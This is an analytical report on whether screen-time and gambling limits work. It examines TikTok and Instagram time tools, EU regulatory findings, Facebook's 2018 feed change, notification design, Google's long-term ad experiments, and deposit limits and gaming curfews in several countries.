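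Parents can impose a real limit through Family Pairing, which links their account to their child's. Once the time runs out, the teenager can continue only with a passcode from the parent (TikTok, 2025). But few families seem to use the feature. TikTok found in its own research that families didn't know it existed, and the company had expected it to have no impact on time spent because so few people would adopt it. According to an internal document, teenagers could also turn Family Pairing off without a PIN, and Massachusetts pointed out that they could avoid its restrictions by opening TikTok in a web browser.

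TikTok therefore applies its weakest limit to every teenager and leaves parents to find the strong one. A company that wanted to cut teenagers' use could instead give parents the passcode by default and let families loosen the limit. This would annoy many parents, some of whom would get a request every evening. That is a real drawback, but TikTok's documents show the company worrying about a different one.

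### Instagram's Take a Break

In December 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, an opt-in feature that suggested a pause after someone had been using the app for a set time. Meta announced that more than 90% of people who turned it on had kept it on.

At the trial in Oakland in August 2026, lawyers for the states produced an internal document showing that, at one point, only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* points out that this figure and the percentage Meta published can both be true, because the published one counts only people who had already chosen the feature. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted on the stand that Meta had published the flattering percentage and withheld the other, according to eNCA (2026).

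Mosseri told the court that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", Michigan Public reported. He objected to the lawyers' emphasis on the low numbers, according to Fortune (2026), and SBS reported that he disputed that adoption was still low. He mainly argued that Instagram had since made the feature a default for teenagers, which it did in September 2024, nearly three years after the launch. The Jerusalem Post reported that Mosseri denied Instagram had stalled, though a former Meta data scientist had testified that the company held back because of its core metrics.

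It isn't clear how much Instagram's leaders knew. A Meta employee named Fogu testified that he had been told to leave data on teenagers' safety out of a presentation to them, which surprised him. He was eventually allowed to describe the data aloud, and the slides linked to reports that contained it. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* also reports that he told Meta's lawyer the presentation became the "catalyst" for Instagram's new accounts for teenagers. The episode supports both sides, since someone tried to keep bad news from executives, who acted after hearing it.

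Instagram has a separate reminder for total daily use. In February 2022, two months after Take a Break appeared, TechCrunch reported that Instagram had raised the lowest available daily limit from 10 minutes to 30. This change may have mattered more than it seems, because only the lowest limits reduced use in the reminder experiments described in the previous section.

### Teen Accounts and an outside test

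In September 2024, Meta began moving all teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts. These accounts notify teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day. They also mute notifications and send automatic replies to direct messages from 10 pm to 7 am. Under-16s need a parent's permission to change these settings, and parents who turn on supervision can set a daily limit or block the app at chosen times.

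Instagram's default is harder to remove than TikTok's because teenagers need a parent's permission. But the default is only a notification, which they can ignore without changing any settings.

In March 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, tested whether the protections worked. He tested them again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The results appeared that September in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by several child-safety organizations.

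The researchers started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements. They left out four that weren't mainly about safety and two that they couldn't test for methodological reasons. For each of the remaining 47, they wrote a scenario that should activate the feature, then tried it on iPhones with accounts set up as teenagers, parents or strangers. They tested the accounts when new and again after two weeks, and recorded their screens.

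A feature got a red rating if it was no longer available or someone could get around it in less than three minutes. Yellow meant it worked with serious limitations, and green meant it worked as Meta described.

| Features tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety features (47) | 30 | 9 | 8 |
| Time spent and compulsive use (7) | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The 60-minute reminder appeared, but a teenager could snooze it for the rest of the day. Only a supervising parent could set a firm limit. Instagram had promised to nudge teenagers who spent more than 10 minutes on one of its features late at night, but the testers could not trigger the message. A teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to work through 50 switches on 10 screens. Quiet Mode, which mutes notifications overnight, did seem to work.

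The test found no option for Take a Break in the settings and no prompt to turn it on. This seems inconsistent with Mosseri's testimony that it had become a default nine months before the second round of tests. The most likely explanation is that he was counting the 60-minute notification in Teen Accounts as the same feature. If so, Meta replaced one reminder with another and left the old one on its list of safety tools. Either way, the list would have misled parents who read it in 2025.

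This method is good at finding features that are missing or easy to evade, but it can't measure how much teenagers use Instagram. It can also miss features that Meta shows only to some users, as in an A/B test, so other users may have received a night-time message that a few test accounts didn't. A feature can also pass the test even if hardly anyone uses it. SBS reported that witnesses in Oakland called both Quiet Mode and Take a Break ineffective.

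Meta responded that the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, as  reported.

Meta also said that teenagers with the new protections spent less time on Instagram at night. If true, that would be better evidence than any list of features. Fairplay had asked Meta to publish the data behind this kind of claim, such as how many teenagers close the app after a reminder and how many snooze the reminder.

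Other platforms have problems similar to Instagram's. According to the Social Science Research Council, researchers who later tested four platforms, including TikTok and Snapchat, found that 51 of 86 advertised child-safety features were broken, hard to find in settings or missing.

### What regulators and courts have concluded

European regulators can demand internal data that outside testers never see. In February 2026, after examining TikTok's documents, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It judged TikTok's time tools ineffective because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It also found that parental controls may not work because they take time and skill to set up. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design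 in breach* (2026) calls for changes to the app's basic design, such as disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks, including at night.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. The maximum fine is 6% of ByteDance's worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

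In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, finding that their time tools, including those on by default for teenagers, "do not lead to a meaningful reduction" in use. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations less focused on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis for this is contestable and that the finding is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

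In November, the Commission issued a preliminary finding about how TikTok's feed recommends more and more of the same harmful content. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, counts this as the third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in a year. None is a final decision, but if the Commission confirms its position on addictive design, a company won't be able to meet its legal duty by adding a dismissible timer to an unchanged feed.

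American courts haven't settled the question. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta ended the Oakland trial on 26 August, in its second week, by agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The jury therefore never decided whether Take a Break was a sincere attempt to reduce use.

The new protections include time limits and curbs on push notifications, according to The Journal. Meta should find it harder to quietly abandon time limits it is obligated to nearly every state to provide than limits it announced in a blog post. Whether they reduce use will depend on the same details that made earlier limits ineffective, especially whether teenagers can dismiss them.

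## Facebook's 2018 feed change and its cut in notifications

On 31 January 2018, Facebook (2018) told investors that it had changed its feed over the previous quarter to show fewer viral videos, which cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. Marketing Dive reported that this was about 5% of the total. Facebook had 1.4 billion daily active users, so the average user spent about two minutes less a day, out of roughly 43.

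In percentage terms, that is more than three times the reduction TikTok later got from its default limit for teenagers. Facebook changed what people saw instead of asking them to stop, so they had no prompt to dismiss.

Some news reports, including Huddleston's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018), instead attributed the drop to a new ranking system that favored posts from friends and family. But Facebook didn't announce that system until January, after the quarter in which use fell.

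Facebook's shares fell by more than 4% in after-hours trading after the news, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*, then recovered and rose 1.3%, according to Huddleston. The same results included a 47% rise in revenue and a fall in daily users in the United States and Canada, from 185 million to 184 million, as Computerworld reported. It was the first such fall in the company's history. The share price therefore doesn't measure investors' reaction to the lost hours alone.

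The advertising figures help explain why Facebook could afford the changes. The average price of an ad had risen 43% in a year, while the number of ads shown had risen only 4%. Nearly all the growth in ad revenue came from price, so a 5% cut in time spent did not visibly reduce it. Facebook may still have given up some revenue, but only the company could estimate how much, and outsiders could not check its figure of 50 million hours either.

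### Trading one metric for another

The January change was broader. Adam Mosseri, who was then in charge of Facebook's feed and now runs Instagram, explained it in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed. It would show fewer posts from publishers and businesses.

The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook, but predicted that the change would be good for the business in the long run.

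Three years later, former employee Frances Haugen leaked thousands of pages of internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on them to report a second motive that Facebook had publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. An employee explained in a training video that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn people into zombies with too much video, but also a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

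To measure its new goal, Facebook gave points to each kind of interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points based on how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, four significant comments earned 120 points, more than 100 likes did. The point total was still an engagement metric, though it rewarded different behavior than time spent did.

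The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook had traded time spent for conversation and return visits, which it thought it needed to keep its users.

Zuckerberg may still have been sincere about well-being, and he had told the public that he expected the business to benefit. But he presented the fall in time spent as a sacrifice without explaining that the company was trying to reverse a decline in comments, another metric it cared about. Someone who knew about that decline would have had less reason to treat the announcement as evidence that Facebook would put well-being ahead of engagement.

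The benefits to users were harder to find. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from the leaked documents and other public sources. In one test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In another, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new feed and a six-month holdout group.

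That null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to a feed typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A feed is only one part of someone's life, and a holdout group can't capture effects that spread between users. Still, Facebook had promised to improve well-being, and users showed no improvement in its own large survey.

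### Side effects and Facebook's reply

Under the new feed ranking, an angry comment could earn a post as many points as a kind one. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the kind of content this rewarded. A BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience.

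Peretti had his own reasons to object, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists shared his concern. They wrote that the company's approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on public posts about topics such as politics and news, and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In Poland, one political party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

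It's hard to say how much of this the change caused. A party has an interest in blaming an algorithm for its own attacks. Data from outside Facebook pointed the same way. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported on an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that divisive topics were doing well and angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that such content might have risen without the change.

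Facebook's response to proposed fixes is more revealing. Part of the formula boosted posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests, weakening this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but she told colleagues afterwards, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

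Facebook came to reject other restraints because of the same metric it had used to justify giving up time spent. But it later ran tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and in August 2021 it said it was expanding them. Its vice president of engineering, Lars Backstrom, said that for sensitive topics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

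Facebook rejected the Journal's wider account of its motives. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" and said not every researcher's proposal was worth the trade-offs. Lena Pietsch, a policy spokeswoman, defended the feed change in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, saying it was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends and that American polarization had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

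Clegg's complaint is partly fair, since employees often write memos to win an argument. Pietsch's point about polarization is also reasonable, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim. They had warned that the ranking system rewarded angry posts, which could be true even if Facebook had little to do with national polarization. Neither Clegg nor Pietsch disputed that Facebook made the change partly because comments were falling.

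### Sending fewer notifications

A notification can bring someone back to an app today, but it can also annoy them enough to switch notifications off. The company then loses its easiest way of reaching them. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that people who keep getting notifications about the same creators may find them "spammy" and disable them, so Instagram began choosing a more varied mix.

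A short test of notification volume mostly captures the visits and misses the people who switch notifications off later. Suppose a company can send many notifications, which produce 100 extra visits a day from a group of users, or half as many, which produce 80. Suppose also that 2% of the remaining recipients switch notifications off each month at the higher volume, and nobody does at the lower one. A two-week test will show that sending fewer reduces these visits by 20%. After 11 months, the two policies produce the same number of visits per day, and after about two years they have produced the same total.

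These numbers are invented, but Meta's analytics team has reported a similar reversal on Facebook. Sending fewer notifications lowered use at first, but the result reversed in a longer test.

Meta found a way to send fewer Instagram notifications without losing visits. Its earlier system chose recipients by predicting who was most likely to click, but many of those people were very active users who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that estimated how much difference each notification would make.

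One user might have a 95% chance of opening Instagram today without a notification and a 96% chance with one, while another has a 20% chance without it and a 30% chance with it. The first is far more likely to click, but a notification raises the second user's chance of visiting by ten times as much. Instagram concentrated on people like the second user, which let it send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement and also saved computing resources.

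People like the first user got fewer interruptions, which they may have appreciated. But the cut didn't reduce their use of the app, and Instagram chose them because it expected them to keep using it. A company can cut notifications this way without giving up engagement.

### How Google measures slow effects

Google's search advertising team faced a similar problem in its experiments on people who learn to ignore bad ads, mentioned earlier. It wanted to know how much its current ads were reducing future clicks. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team measured this.

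If Google shows one group of users fewer ads for three months, their clicks will differ from everyone else's for two reasons. They have fewer ads to click on today, and they may have learned that Google's ads are worth looking at. The learned effect is usually much smaller, and seasonal changes or changes to Google's other systems can easily hide it. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for those changes statistically, so they redesigned the experiment.

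Their first solution was to show both groups the same ads after the three months. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned. This worked, but the team had to wait until the end for an answer.

To follow the learning as it happened, they added another group that saw fewer ads for only one day. Google drew a new random set of users for this group each day, from a large pool of people who normally saw the usual number of ads. On any given day, the long-term group and the one-day group saw the same kind of page. They differed only in what they had seen before, so comparing their clicks revealed the learned effect so far. (Google actually tracked cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a browser, so someone who cleared their cookies looked like a new person.)

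Across ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off. An exponential curve described this reasonably well:

learned effect after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

Here *L* is the eventual effect and *k* is the speed of learning, which was similar in all ten cases. If half of the learning took 60 days, for example, a two-week test would capture only about 15% of it.

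Whether people clicked more or less in future depended largely on the quality of the ads they had already seen, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they led to were. Google could therefore predict the long-run result from measures available in a short test. The researchers acknowledged that they had very few cases with which to build this model, because each took about three months to produce. They were also less able to predict the effects of changes to the page's design than the effects of changes in ad quality.

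The method gave Google a reason to show fewer ads. If removing the weakest ads immediately reduces clicks by 10%, users need to become about 11% more willing to click on the remaining ads to make up the loss. The learned effects were strong on smartphones, where Google gradually halved the ads it showed over two years and found that the change helped both users and the business.

### When the loss doesn't come back

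Other companies have also seen results reverse. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They write that tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks, while teams may compare their work with a holdout group over six to 12 months. Some effects take more than 12 months to appear.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
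|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, watch time had recovered and exceeded the holdout group's |
| Facebook turned off many of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group | Posts viewed rose about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| Facebook showed posts in a more chronological order | Time spent fell 3% after 10 days in a 2018 test | In a separate 2020 test, time spent was 20% lower on average over three months |

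The first two rows support the idea that the benefits of restraint can make up for the losses it causes. In the Facebook case, a manager who looked only at the first month would have concluded that clickbait was good for business.

The third row shows that a company can't count on this. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on chronological feeds for months or years continued to spend less time there and were more likely to leave. The comparison isn't entirely fair to chronological feeds, because the usual feeds also included quality filters and years of other improvements. But a company that replaced its personalized feed with a chronological one would probably lose users as well as time spent on the product.

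Companies also choose which results to publish. They have good reason to write an engineering post about a restraint that turned out to be profitable, but they would probably keep the result internal if it had cost them money for two years. The published reversals show that short tests can mislead, but outsiders can't infer from them how often restraint is profitable.

The successful cases all removed things that annoy people, such as bad ads, repetitive notifications and clickbait. Removing them gives users more of what they want and in time benefits the company, because annoyed people click less or leave. A feed that someone enjoys but can't put down is a different problem, because that person may not intend to leave.

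This matters most for heavy users. The retention arithmetic described earlier works only if people would otherwise have left. If a company helps someone cut their use of an app from three hours a day to two, and that person would have stayed for years anyway, the company loses an hour of their attention every day and gets nothing in return. A retention test won't detect the problem if the user is unhappy about those three hours but keeps coming back.

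Averages can hide the effect on this group. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may come from a 10% change among a tenth of them. A company could find that the overall gains from a new restraint offset its losses, then keep it for casual users and exempt the heaviest ones, who provide the most minutes and are the least likely to leave. It could instead check whether the restraint helps people who struggle to stop, but the business case for fewer notifications gives it no reason to.

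### Instagram's hidden like counts

In a 2019 test that employees called Project Daisy, Instagram hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. The change worked against the company's metrics, but it wasn't a self-limiting feature, because its purpose was to make people less anxious about likes. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft discussion paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reproduces the test's results from the documents Haugen leaked.

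| Measure, all Instagram users | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Time spent | −0.29% | ±0.24 points |
| Daily active users | −0.09% | ±0.07 points |
| Comments | −2.1% | ±0.7 points |

After seven weeks, younger users with hidden like counts were slightly less likely to compare their likes with other people's, but they didn't feel noticeably better when looking at their feeds. They also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, which some people considered a loss.

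The research team tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram in March 2020, but called the decision "a judgment call". The team cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" in favor of launching. A later internal document discussed blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. The advertising figures covered about two weeks and the surveys seven, so they couldn't show whether the losses would have shrunk over a year, as YouTube's did.

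Instagram finally released the option to hide like counts in May 2021, switched off by default. It explained that some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when Instagram hid them by default.

The second figure partly supports Instagram's explanation, since it implies that about two-thirds of people turned the counts back on. But it also means that switching the feature off by default cut the number of people using it by a factor of nearly 50, and presumably prevented most of the revenue loss.

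## Betting limits and gaming curfews required by law

Online betting sites offered deposit limits about a decade before phones had timers. A deposit limit caps the money a customer can pay into a gambling account in a day, a week or a month. Some governments have since made betting limits compulsory, and China restricts the hours children can spend on video games. These laws help show whether a limit works better when the law requires companies to impose it.

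### Who pays for online gambling

British online gambling firms won £7.8 billion from customers in the year to March 2025, according to the Gambling Commission, the national regulator. Most of that money probably came from a small minority. David Forrest and Ian McHale of the University of Liverpool found that the top 10% of online gamblers supplied 79% of revenue, and the top 5% just over two-thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*. Their records covered 139,152 accounts at seven operators but date from 2018 and 2019, according to Focus Gaming News' *New UK study finds 79% of online gaming revenue comes from 10%*. Betting was also concentrated in a newer study of 926,086 online casino players in six countries. In the United States, the top 20% accounted for 95% of the money bet, according to Rose (2026), in *New Study*.

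Norway's state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, records nearly every bet under the player's name. Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues analyzed a random 2% of its 2019 customers in *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (2024).

| Norsk Tipping product | Share of losses from top 1% | From top 5% | From top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 18% | 40% | 52% |
| Lotto (lottery) | 11% | 28% | 41% |
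| KongKasino (online casino) | 16% | 52% | 72% |
| Oddsen (sports betting) | 31% | 66% | 79% |

If a limit cut spending by the top tenth of customers by a quarter, an operator with the British pattern of revenue would lose about 20% of its income. The same cut among the other nine-tenths would cost it about 5%. Forrest and McHale warned that hard limits could pose an "existential threat" to regulated operators if they curtailed enough revenue or drove big spenders to unregulated sites. Not every big spender has a gambling problem, but a limit costs a betting firm the most revenue when it works on the customers who lose the most.

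### How the tools work

Customers who set a voluntary deposit limit choose the amount themselves. They can usually lower it immediately, but they can raise it only after a cooling-off period. This delay prevents them from raising the limit during the losing streak that makes them want to.

Under a mandatory limit, the law or the operator either requires every customer to choose a maximum amount or sets a ceiling that nobody can exceed.

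Self-exclusion bars a person from gambling for a chosen period. Someone who excludes themselves from one site would otherwise be able to open an account at another, so Britain requires every licensed online operator to take part in a single scheme, Gamstop. People register once, for at least six months, and can't cancel early. Social networks have no equivalent. Self-exclusion only helps people who have decided to stop altogether, and it doesn't cover unlicensed sites.

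### Prompts to set a limit

Few customers look for a deposit limit on their own, so one remedy is to prompt them to set a limit. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested this at Paf, a publicly governed operator in Finland's Åland Islands. Paf randomly assigned new customers to four groups. Three groups saw the prompt, one during registration, one just before the first deposit and one just after it. The fourth saw no prompt but could find the tool in their profile. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 people who mainly played online slots.

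Of the players who saw the prompt while registering, 45% set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those who saw no prompt. Their losses didn't detectably fall, even among the most active tenth of players. The estimate is consistent with anything from a roughly 20% cut to a 7% rise in losing players' losses, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Customers had chosen their own limits, and about a third of those who set one later raised or removed it, although they had to wait seven days for the change. About a quarter of all players never came back after their first day, so a limit had no later betting to reduce. The researchers also couldn't see whether people who reached their limit went to another site.

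Among customers who saw the prompt before their first deposit, those who set a limit and kept it lost less than those who set none. But the prompt itself made no measurable difference. More cautious people were probably just more willing to accept a limit. An operator could truthfully advertise the comparison and still mislead people about whether the prompt worked.

### Changing the suggested amount

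The Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that applies psychology to public policy, tested changes to the list of limits that customers could choose from on the betting site bet365. The list went up to £100,000, and the team suspected that such large figures led people to choose higher limits, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In early 2020, bet365 invited 45,000 existing customers to set a limit, and 1,731 did. Some saw the usual list, some saw a list that stopped at £250, and some saw an empty box.

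Both new designs, the shorter list and the empty box, reduced the limits people chose by about 45%. Over the next 30 days, people who set limits deposited an estimated 4% less with the shorter list and 18% less with the box, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among everyone invited, average deposits were £399 with the usual list, £423 with the shorter list and £402 with the box. These averages don't show whether the box reduced deposits among people who set limits, because they were only 4% of those invited, and an 18% cut in their deposits would lower the overall average by less than 1%.

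Many of the lower limits were probably still too high to restrict gambling. The median limit in the empty-box group was £7.10 a day, or about £213 a month, while the median customer invited to the trial deposited £100 in 30 days. Customers who set limits gambled somewhat more than others, but many could have kept gambling as before without reaching their limit.

A second trial tested ways to make people feel more committed to their limits, such as asking them to advise someone else who was setting one. It involved 861 customers, according to GambleAware, the charity that funded the work. The Behavioural Insights Team reported that deposits didn't change and that fewer people set a limit, perhaps because of the extra steps.

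Filling in a low limit in advance looks more promising. In an online experiment with 2,114 British adults, the Behavioural Insights Team required some participants to set a limit and started them at £50, which they could change. Their limits averaged £62, compared with £80 for people who had to fill in an empty box. Nobody was gambling real money, so the experiment shows only that the starting value affects the limit people choose.

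### Britain's new rules

Since 31 October 2025, gambling operators in Britain have had to ask new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, and customers who decline must confirm that choice. Those who set a limit type the amount into an empty box, where the operator may not suggest a figure (Williams, Gambling Commission, *Changes to customer-led tools*, 2025).

More rules, on how operators define deposit limits, took effect on 30 September 2026 after a three-month delay to give operators more time for technical work. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* (2025) explains that some operators had changed what they meant by a deposit limit. Suppose a customer with a weekly limit of £100 deposits £100, wins, and withdraws £60. A "gross" limit blocks further deposits that week, but a "net" limit subtracts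 withdrawals, so the customer can deposit another £60. Operators must now offer gross limits at least as prominently as any other kind, and may call only those "deposit limits". Customers who reach one must wait for the period to restart, or ask for a higher limit and wait 24 hours.

These rules prevent operators from steering people towards high limits. But they also rule out a low starting value, the design that reduced chosen limits in the £50 experiment. Customers can still choose a very high amount, refuse to set one, or open an account elsewhere. Judging by the Paf trial, the rules will probably lead many more customers to set limits but reduce losses slightly at most.

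The Commission is treating the biggest spenders separately. In the first stage of its financial risk assessments, net deposits of more than £5,000 in 24 hours will trigger a credit check, as Evans (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission confirms phased financial risk assessments launch*. The threshold will eventually fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, with lower thresholds for people under 25.

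A check doesn't itself limit betting, so its effect will depend on what operators do with the result. *What do they say they are doing?*, a study of Swedish operators' plans for protecting customers, found that operators often let customers who say they can afford it go past their limits.

### Norway's compulsory limits

Norsk Tipping requires players to set their own loss limit before they play. SBC News (2025) reported that the average limit is NOK 3,600 a month, or about €300, and that players aged 25 and over can't lose more than NOK 20,000 (about €1,700). Gaming Intelligence reported that the ceiling is NOK 3,000 for players aged 20 and 21 and NOK 5,000 for those aged 22 to 24.

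The overall ceiling limits very few people. In the data Rossow and colleagues analyzed, 99% of losing players lost less than NOK 41,732 in 2019, about a sixth of what the ceiling allowed.

Norsk Tipping's lower ceilings on particular games have more effect. Multix, a slot-style game on terminals in places such as kiosks and pubs, had a ceiling of NOK 2,700 a month, or NOK 32,400 a year. The largest loss among the sampled Multix players was exactly NOK 32,400, so the ceiling clearly held. The top 1% of players accounted for only 6% of losses on Multix, compared with 16% at KongKasino, which had no lower ceiling of its own that year. The ceiling may not explain the whole gap, because different people may play in kiosks and online.

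The number of problem gamblers in Norway also fell, from an estimated 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in 2023, according to a University of Bergen survey reported in Focus Gaming News' *Survey shows notable drop in gambling harm in Norway*. The regulator partly credited tighter loss limits on casino games. It also cited banks blocking payments to illegal sites, an end to illegal television advertising, and a national debt register, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes.

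State ownership probably makes restraint easier. In a randomized trial described in *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, state-owned Norsk Tipping phoned some of its heaviest gamblers to talk about their habits. Over the next year, their expected losses (the amount they staked multiplied by the house's advantage) fell by 30%, compared with 7% for similar customers it didn't call. A private operator that did this would be paying staff to reduce its revenue from its best customers.

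### Moving to a rival

A limit at one company may send people to another. In the summer of 2020, Sweden temporarily capped weekly deposits at online casinos, but it applied the cap to each operator separately. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) surveyed 619 customers of a state-owned operator. Many of those stopped by the cap went on to gamble elsewhere, but 39% of those who knew it had stopped them believed it had reduced their gambling.

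Norway's limits apply to an operator with a legal monopoly on most kinds of gambling, and players there seem to have switched to other operators less. In a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, very few said they had gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit, according to *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*. People may be reluctant to admit this, but market estimates also suggest that switching is limited. Foreign operators have about 13% of Norway's gambling market, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026).

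Unlicensed sites have a larger share of the market for the games that most need limits. Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* reports that they had 22–28% of the market for the riskiest casino-style games in 2024, down from 35% a year earlier. The regulator attributed the fall to its blocking of websites and payments, so limits that cover every legal operator also need enforcement against illegal ones.

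Spain will introduce a nationwide deposit limit for online gamblers in March 2027, according to Dawson (2026) in *Spain to introduce new online gambling deposit limits next March*. In Britain, new gaming machines must have time and loss limits from June 2027, but existing machines are exempt, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. A player who dislikes the limits may be able to move to an older machine in the same room.

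### China's gaming curfew

In November 2019, China ordered online game companies to stop under-18s from playing for more than 90 minutes a day (three hours on public holidays) or between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021, it limited play to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, examined 7 billion hours of play in China, using records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. They compared the 11 weeks before the 2019 rule with the 11 weeks after it, and counted a profile as heavy if it was active for more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of heavy profiles rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Several other countries saw similar or larger increases at the time, so the researchers don't think the rule backfired. They found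 no reduction after the 2021 rule either.

Zendle and colleagues consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, but their data offer only weak support for this. The records don't include ages, and most of the players were probably adults. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy profiles in the Unity data, a rule that stopped all of them from playing heavily would have reduced the total only from 0.77% to 0.72%. Even if their share had been twice as large, the total would have fallen only to 0.67%. Ordinary week-to-week variation was larger than either drop.

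The Unity data also come mainly from small developers. Tencent told investors that minors' share of playing time had fallen to 0.7% by September 2021, which suggests the rules had a real effect at the biggest company. But some children may have borrowed an adult's account, and others may have moved to small games whose makers didn't check ages. The study is good evidence against a large overall fall in heavy play in the part of the market it covers, but it can't show whether children played less.

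In 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online games after midnight, then repealed the law a decade later. An analysis of survey answers suggested that the law hadn't reduced playing time, though people often misjudge how long they play.

### What makes a limit hold

A mandatory limit does little if it is set too high. The betting site bwin imposed deposit limits on all its customers, but only 160 of 47,000 (0.3%) exceeded them in two years, according to *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008). A company can afford to impose a limit that affects so few of its customers.

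A delay before raising a betting limit could plausibly help gamblers, but these trials largely left that untested. Paf made people wait seven days to raise a limit, much longer than Britain requires, and its prompts still had no clear effect on losses. None of the trials compared different delays, so they can't show how much a delay helps someone whose limit is low enough to restrict their betting.

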